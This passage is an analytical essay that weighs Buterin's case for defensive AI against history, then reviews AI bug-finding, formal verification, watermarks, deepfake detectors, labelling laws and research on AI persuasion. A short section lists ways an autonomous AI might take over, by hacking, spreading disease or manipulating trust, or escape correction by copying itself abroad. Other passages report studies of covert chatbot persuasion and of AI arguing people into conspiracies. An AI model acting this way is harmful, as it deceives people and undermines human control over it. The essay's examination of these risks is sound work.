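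The essay's practical proposals are less developed. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin wants many organisations to hold defensive AI tools and suggests physically splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between countries. He also sympathises with companies that publish their weights. Publication would spread power, but it would also give attackers the same model as defenders, so it helps only where defence has the advantage. Email instead became concentrated in a few dominant providers, which could enforce rules that smaller ones could not.

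Buterin's readers seem to share his dislike of concentrated control. In 2023 he asked people on three platforms whether they would rather let one organisation monopolise a dangerous technology or delay it for ten years. Large majorities on all three chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. However, his followers are not typical of the public.

### From past remedies to AI

The argument from history for building defensive AI has four premises and a conclusion:

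1. Print, radio and email did serious harm.
2. The harm later declined.
3. Newer technology helped to reduce it.
4. AI will do similar kinds of harm and leave a similar amount of time to respond.
5. Newer technology built for defence will therefore reduce the harm from AI.

The first premise holds for spam and for hate radio in Rwanda, but it is uncertain for the religious wars. The second holds for religious war and for spam reaching inboxes, but less clearly for online fraud. The third holds for spam filters and HTTPS, though companies also had to agree on rules and enforce them. It mostly fails for religious war, which legal settlements did more to end than newer technology did, and for Nazi and Rwandan radio, which armies silenced. So even if AI were just like earlier information technologies, these cases would support building defensive tools and institutions together, not tools alone.

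The fourth premise is the weakest, and Buterin does not fully accept it. In his 2023 essay, he argues that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and requires unusual care. But he also takes comfort from the essay's chart of life expectancy over the past century, which shows both world wars as brief dips in a long rise. The chart is good evidence that past technology did more good than harm, but not that new technology is unlikely to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to draw a chart if a technology had done so.

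There are also very few cases. Suppose we count print, radio, email, the web and social media as five technologies that societies survived. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of a disaster with no recovery, the chance of surviving all five would have been

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

Five recoveries would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk had been that high. Historians have good reason to think the risk from print was far lower, since no pamphlet could have ended civilisation, but that reason comes from how print works, not from the number of recoveries.

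Defenders of d/acc can make a similar reply. They do not need history to show that encryption protects a password, because they can explain mathematically why it does. Such an explanation is a better reason to trust a particular defence than five old cases are, but it does not show that anyone will build the right defences in time.

### The cost of waiting

Europe's religious wars continued for more than a century after Luther's Theses, and HTTPS took about two decades to become normal. A harm that grows quickly could do most of its damage during such a wait. If it doubles every six months and the remedy takes five years, it doubles ten times:

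2^10 = 1,024.

The harm is then about a thousand times as large as it was at the start, and most of the total damage comes late. If the first six months did one unit of damage, the ten half-years did 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units, 768 of them in the last two. Having the remedy a year sooner would have prevented three-quarters of the damage.

Few harms keep doubling for so long, because people change their habits or run out of money to lose, and eventually there is nobody left to reach. But the example shows why Buterin thinks a year or two could be so valuable. If a pause stopped the growth for two of the five years while work on the remedy continued, the harm would double only six times, growing 64-fold.

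Optimists reply that AI may also speed up defence. Buterin points out that AI already makes software much quicker to write, and that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, is improving. If AI cut the wait for a remedy from five years to two, the harm in the example would grow 16-fold instead of a thousandfold. But AI may speed up the harm as well. If the harm doubled every 2.4 months instead of every six, it would still grow a thousandfold in those two years. For the optimists to be right, AI has to help defenders more than it helps attackers, or help them sooner.

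A remedy that arrives after an irreversible harm is too late. Earlier information technologies contributed to some irreversible harms, such as executions for witchcraft, and later reforms did nothing for the people executed. But those losses fell on part of a society, and the rest could learn from them. People who worry about superintelligence fear a mistake that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

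The best answer is to have the defence ready beforehand. When the DigiNotar attack began, for example, Chrome already contained the list of keys that exposed the forged certificate. But having the technology ready is not always enough. In 1994 the United States had radio-jamming aircraft but no legal authority or plan for using them in Rwanda.

Some defences also cannot be built before the threat appears. Paul Graham trained his spam filter on about 4,000 spam messages that spammers had already sent. Defences against dangerous AI may likewise depend on studying AI that is already somewhat dangerous, in which case slowing all AI research would delay the defences too. Air filters and secure software are easier to prepare in advance because they block many kinds of attack, so defenders don't need to know which one is coming.

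### Whether attack or defence gains more

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI safety, argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that AI may favour attackers when the target is a person's mind, because success at manipulation is easy to measure. A program can try many messages and keep those that change what people believe or do. A program that protects people must tell manipulation from honest argument, which is harder because both can change a person's mind.

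This is a sharper form of Buterin's distinction between cyber-defence and info-defence. Community Notes avoids the problem by relying on agreement between raters from different camps, but it needs a public post that many people can see and judge. Raters cannot see the private conversation in which a chatbot influences one user.

When the target is a computer, the advantage may change as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) used simple models of land invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, an invader can find gaps in the line when each side has few troops, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps.

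A made-up program with ten hidden flaws shows how this can happen with software. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
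|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The attacker and defender are equally good at finding flaws in every row. Better tools help the attacker at first, because the attacker needs only one flaw and the defender still misses many. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, hardly any are left to exploit.

This supports using AI to search for flaws, though security may get worse before it improves. The example assumes that the defender repairs flaws immediately and adds no new ones, but many organisations take months to install patches. If both sides use the same AI model, their searches will not be independent, which favours whoever searches first. This model of finding and repairing flaws does not apply to persuasion, because people have no finite list of flaws that someone could repair.

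Cyber-defence is not entirely safe either. HTTPS works because nobody can break the mathematics behind it in a reasonable time. In October 2026, Buterin warned that progress in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital money and private messages (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). If that happened, HTTPS, his favourite example of painless defence, would need replacing, and standards bodies and software makers would have to coordinate the change.

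### Systems that act on their own

People decided what to print and sought out radio listeners, so institutions could work by changing what those people had to gain or lose. Radio station owners feared losing their licences, sellers of pirated software lost their bank accounts, and a tribunal sent the founder of a hate radio station to prison. By contrast, an AI system that pursued its own goals might have no licence to lose and no fear of prison. Unlike an air filter, a defensive AI system could also turn out to be untrustworthy.

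Buterin's answer begins by listing ways such a system could take over. It could hack computers, release an engineered disease, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another. Defences against hackers, viruses and propaganda would therefore help whether the attacker was a person or a machine. This is a strong reason to build them anyway, but his list leaves out the possibility that people might hand over control willingly, one decision at a time, because the systems were useful.

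He also wants people to avoid building highly independent systems. Liability for users is partly meant to encourage tools that respond closely to human instructions. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's account of creating an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning that a system does more before anyone checks it. But companies have a commercial reason to sell agents that need less supervision, so closer control would probably have to be required by rules.

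Those who most expect autonomous AI generally put more weight on delay than on defensive tools. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to postpone superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to ban runaway increases in AI capability and verify that both comply. Researchers then spend a cautious decade learning to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Even with this delay, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan relies on an institution that would be difficult to establish, because the two governments would have to inspect each other's most valuable technology. The 1936 treaty against radio propaganda failed partly because the most dangerous states never joined.

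### AI as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the view of AI as an independent agent and compare large AI models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can act on it without knowing anything about the harvest. In their view, a language model sums up a vast amount of human writing in a similar way. Somebody who asks one for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the ratings that workers gave the model's answers during training.

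Every such summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to omit can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good wheat with worse and sell it all at the higher grade, while the farmers who had supplied the good wheat got none of the gain. A better machine for handling grain would not have settled the resulting dispute, which was about who defined the grades and who profited from them.

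Farrell and colleagues therefore look to institutions. Editors, peer review and libel law limited the harms of print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators did the same for markets. These institutions worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and came about only through long campaigns. This fits the earlier history well, including how slowly institutions developed. The Royal Society did not ask for regular written referees' reports until 167 years after its journal began.

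Like Danaher, they count institutions as a kind of technology. Once we separate devices from institutions, their argument supports paying more attention to institutions than d/acc does, and asking who gains from a model as well as who might use it to attack.

People who expect autonomous AI object that this describes the AI of a few years ago. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day seek the truth and set its own goals as people do, but they wrote in March 2025 that all existing systems were far from this and that making large models bigger would not change it. That claim seems outdated in at least one respect. Buterin writes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026, and a proof that no human had found is more than a summary of what people had already written.

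An AI system's ability to prove theorems does not show that it has goals of its own. Comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies can still explain much of what it does to jobs, newspapers and government, but the comparison offers little help if a system begins to act against the people who run it. Editors and libel courts can correct a publisher because it cannot copy itself to another country overnight, whereas an AI system might be able to.

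### State laws on spam and AI

In the United States, the dispute over institutions is partly about whether the states or the federal government may create them. Coyne, whose history of spam policy appeared in Issues in Science and Technology, compares recent attempts to override state AI laws with the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which replaced most state laws on commercial email with a weaker federal one. Ron Wyden, one of the act's sponsors, told the Senate that a "state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense" for email. OpenAI also warned the White House that a "patchwork" of AI laws could slow innovation and weaken America's lead.

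A proposal by Senator Ted Cruz to ban state AI laws for ten years failed in 2025. President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which makes states' access to certain federal broadband grants depend on repealing AI laws that the administration considers onerous. Coyne accepts that uniform rules have benefits, such as simpler compliance. But she objects that companies tend to ask for them when state rules become strict or expensive, and that CAN-SPAM stopped the states from finding out which rules worked.

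The comparison between spam laws and AI laws has limits. Stricter state laws might not have reduced spam much, since many spammers were out of reach. State AI laws have a better chance of reaching the companies they regulate, because a handful of large, easily identified companies, many of them in California, develop the leading American models. For the same reason, one state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, so the companies have a fairer complaint than the email advertisers had. Neither a state nor Congress can easily reach a foreign company that publishes its model for anyone to download.

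## AI as a defence so far: software flaws, forged media and persuasion

Companies already use AI for defence. Besides filtering email and drafting Community Notes, AI finds flaws in software, detects forged recordings and argues people out of false beliefs. Buterin's d/acc programme depends on defences like these keeping up with attacks. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people repair them. Many platforms don't use the available tools for identifying forged media. AI can spread false beliefs about as easily as it can correct them.

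### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. The company wanted them to repair important software before attackers had equally capable models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly the first month.

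Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this search, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of them for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
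| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 | 3 |

For every flaw that maintainers fixed in those 164 days, the models found about 28 more possible ones. By November, maintainers knew of 4,458 flaws that they had not fixed. At the same pace, they would need nearly four years to fix them all.

The security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Depending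 on the count, maintainers had fixed 4 or 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

Both percentages make the maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted about 2,100 open reports in early September, so roughly half of November's total was less than two months old. Researchers conventionally give maintainers about 90 days before publishing a flaw.

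### Why repairs are slow

Most of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the flaws its models find, judge how serious they are and write reports. By November the firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966, and Anthropic calls this review the slowest step. Volunteer maintainers then have to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy now promises to aim for a pace that each project can sustain.

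Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service, started in October 2026, that lets projects receive reports without this review, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published its assessment of 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 19 were not security flaws, six were minor ones and nine were still awaiting a decision. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the flaws they checked, but they count a flaw as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. As with spam filters, false alarms take up the recipient's time, and the maintainers who receive these reports may be unpaid.

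Companies that repair their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In spring 2026 Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, and within three weeks customers had used it to patch over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers, who had reports from the stronger model, had fixed 97 by then. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the gap is too large for the quality of the AI to explain. The businesses had paid staff and could change their own code without asking anyone.

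Microsoft is a still larger example. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). A year earlier, it was averaging around 100 a month (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI for the increase. But a fix protects only the customers who install it, and the delay has moved from Microsoft's programmers to its customers. Corporate security teams often test each update before installing it, in case it interferes with other software.

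AI might remove some of these delays by writing the repairs too, but so far it is worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six difficult cases are little evidence of how well AI repairs ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, a bad patch is dangerous because people stop looking for the flaw it was meant to fix.

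### Attackers' use of the flaws

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that people recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws in the first ten and a half months of 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Attackers use very few of them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number newly published. This ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026.

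The lower percentage does not mean fewer attacks. Exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent over the previous six months while published flaws rose by 45 per cent, so the ratio fell to

1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.76

of its earlier value. The flood of newly published flaws had not produced a matching flood of attacks. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and evidence of an attack often appears months or years later.

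Defenders can therefore get most of the benefit by fixing the right flaws first. Of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed by mid-October, only 26 had appeared that year on the US government's list of flaws under attack. The list helps people set priorities, but flaws are added only after somebody has been attacked.

Attack capability is also improving quickly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded in taking over the network. The median cost for the newer of the two models was $168.

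The conditions favoured the AI models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder, but it may also be running software it has not updated for months. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theoretical models, the defender has the advantage once both sides invest heavily, but only if defenders close the gaps they find. While thousands of known flaws remain unfixed, the same improvement in AI can help the attacker.

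### What a proof guarantees

Searching for flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. A tester can run a program on a million inputs without a crash, and the next input may still crash it. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving a statement about every permitted input at once. With AI, it works in three steps:

1. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do.
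2. An AI model writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker, which is a small and carefully tested program, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing machine-checked proofs suits language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Unlike a reported flaw, a proof doesn't need an outside firm to confirm it.

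The method used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude took a few weeks to write proofs covering 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing test programs that feed unusual data to a library and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing or mishandling memory.

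Each proof gives a strong guarantee, but only for one test program, and other software may call parts of the library that the test program never uses. The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V chip, though most laptops and phones use other chips. They also rely on a simplified description of Linux. The proofs do not show that a library does its job correctly. A login program that accepts an empty password could pass because it never crashes. In some cases Claude had to repair the library before completing the proof, so users of the old version get no protection.

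Even so, memory errors are a good place to start. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that they make up 70 per cent of all security flaws. It also warns that developers may not adopt verified code even when it exists. If proofs became easy to produce, people would still have to decide what the specification should say and get the proven version into use. Most sites adopted HTTPS only after the introduction of free certificates and then browser warnings, and verified software may need a similar push from large buyers or regulators.

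### Watermarks, signed records and detectors

For forged pictures, recordings and text, there are three main kinds of defensive tool. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator puts into whatever it makes. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model leans towards the green ones. Suppose the two groups are equal in size. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about 100 green words in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. A text with 140 green words is

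(140 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 5.6

standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. If someone rewords half the text, the expected number of green words falls to 120, or 2.8 standard deviations. About one human text in 400 would score as high, so a teacher who relied on this test would soon accuse an innocent student.

Google had added its SynthID watermark to more than 10 billion items by May 2025. But a generator's owner has to choose to use a watermark, and someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can usually switch the watermark off.

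A signed record of origin works more like a website's certificate. The camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a statement of how it made or changed the file, and signs it with a secret key. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but a screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites delete it. A missing record doesn't prove that a photograph is fake, since most genuine photographs have none.

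The third tool, a detector, looks for traces of AI in the file and needs no help from whoever made the file, but it makes more mistakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media. The detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test collections, on a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts.

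If fakes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more real pictures than fake ones. Suppose 10,000 of a million pictures are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of the real pictures. It will flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 real pictures, so only about 15 per cent of the pictures it flags will be fake.

Unlike detectors, signed records are limited mainly by how platforms handle them, not by technology. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a signed record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Indicator posted 516 AI-made items across several platforms that year, and about 30 per cent were correctly labelled. Some of the platforms belonged to companies that had helped to develop the standard for signed records.

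### Labelling laws

Legislators have begun to require labels, and the newest rules deal with platforms as well as generators.

| Place | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | AI services add visible labels and hidden data. Platforms check for the data and label suspected AI content. |
| European Union | August 2026 | Providers make AI output detectable by machine. People or companies that publish deepfakes in professional use disclose them. |
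| California | August 2026 | Large providers of AI generators add hidden marks to images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool. |
| California | January 2027 | Large platforms show users the records of origin that files carry, and may not knowingly remove them. |

The European Union gave generators already on the market a few months longer to comply. It is too early to measure the effect of most of these laws. Like the CAN-SPAM Act, they are weak against fraudsters, who are already breaking the law and have no reason to add a label. They may do more to get honest files labelled, which would gradually make unlabelled ones look suspicious. California's rule for platforms is probably the most useful, because platforms are where the records now disappear.

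### Deezer and AI-generated music

Without waiting for such laws, the music streaming service Deezer uses a detector to find fully AI-generated tracks, labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in January 2025, and that they make up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

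AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of listening on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, typically generated by programs that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent, a remedy similar to closing spammers' merchant accounts.

Most new tracks by unknown musicians attract few listeners anyway, so Deezer's policy is not the only reason for the low figure. Detection is also fairly easy for the software, because a few popular generators make much of the music. But in a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 per cent failed to tell AI-generated tracks from human ones. The software only identifies the tracks. Without the company's rule on how to treat them, they would compete for recommendations and royalties like any others.

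### Persuasion and correction

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Secret persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to change their minds. Over eight weeks, opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. One point could matter in a close election, but the larger effect came from a conversation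 that people could recognise as persuasion and could leave.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Each then had a short conversation with a model that responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This is a technical advance over printed rebuttals, which cannot reply to each reader's own reasons.

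Chatbots do not persuade equally well in every setting. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested them on 930 parents who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. After three minutes of conversation, parents' stated intention to vaccinate was 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than among parents who received no message. But official leaflets, an older medium backed by a public health service, worked at least as well. The chatbots' effect had faded by a follow-up 15 days later, while the leaflets' was still visible after 45 days.

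A further problem is that the method doesn't favour the truth. In a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues had a model argue either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. AI persuasion was therefore not what Scott Alexander calls an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for the side that is right. A second, corrective conversation reversed the damage, but the people who most need one may never ask for it.

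Warnings that AI wrote a message have not helped much either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them made no clear difference, although almost all of those readers believed the label. Labelling laws may therefore help people identify a forged recording without making them harder to persuade.

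Costello and colleagues found a more promising safeguard that developers can apply. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The instruction is easy to add, but whoever runs the model must choose to include it.
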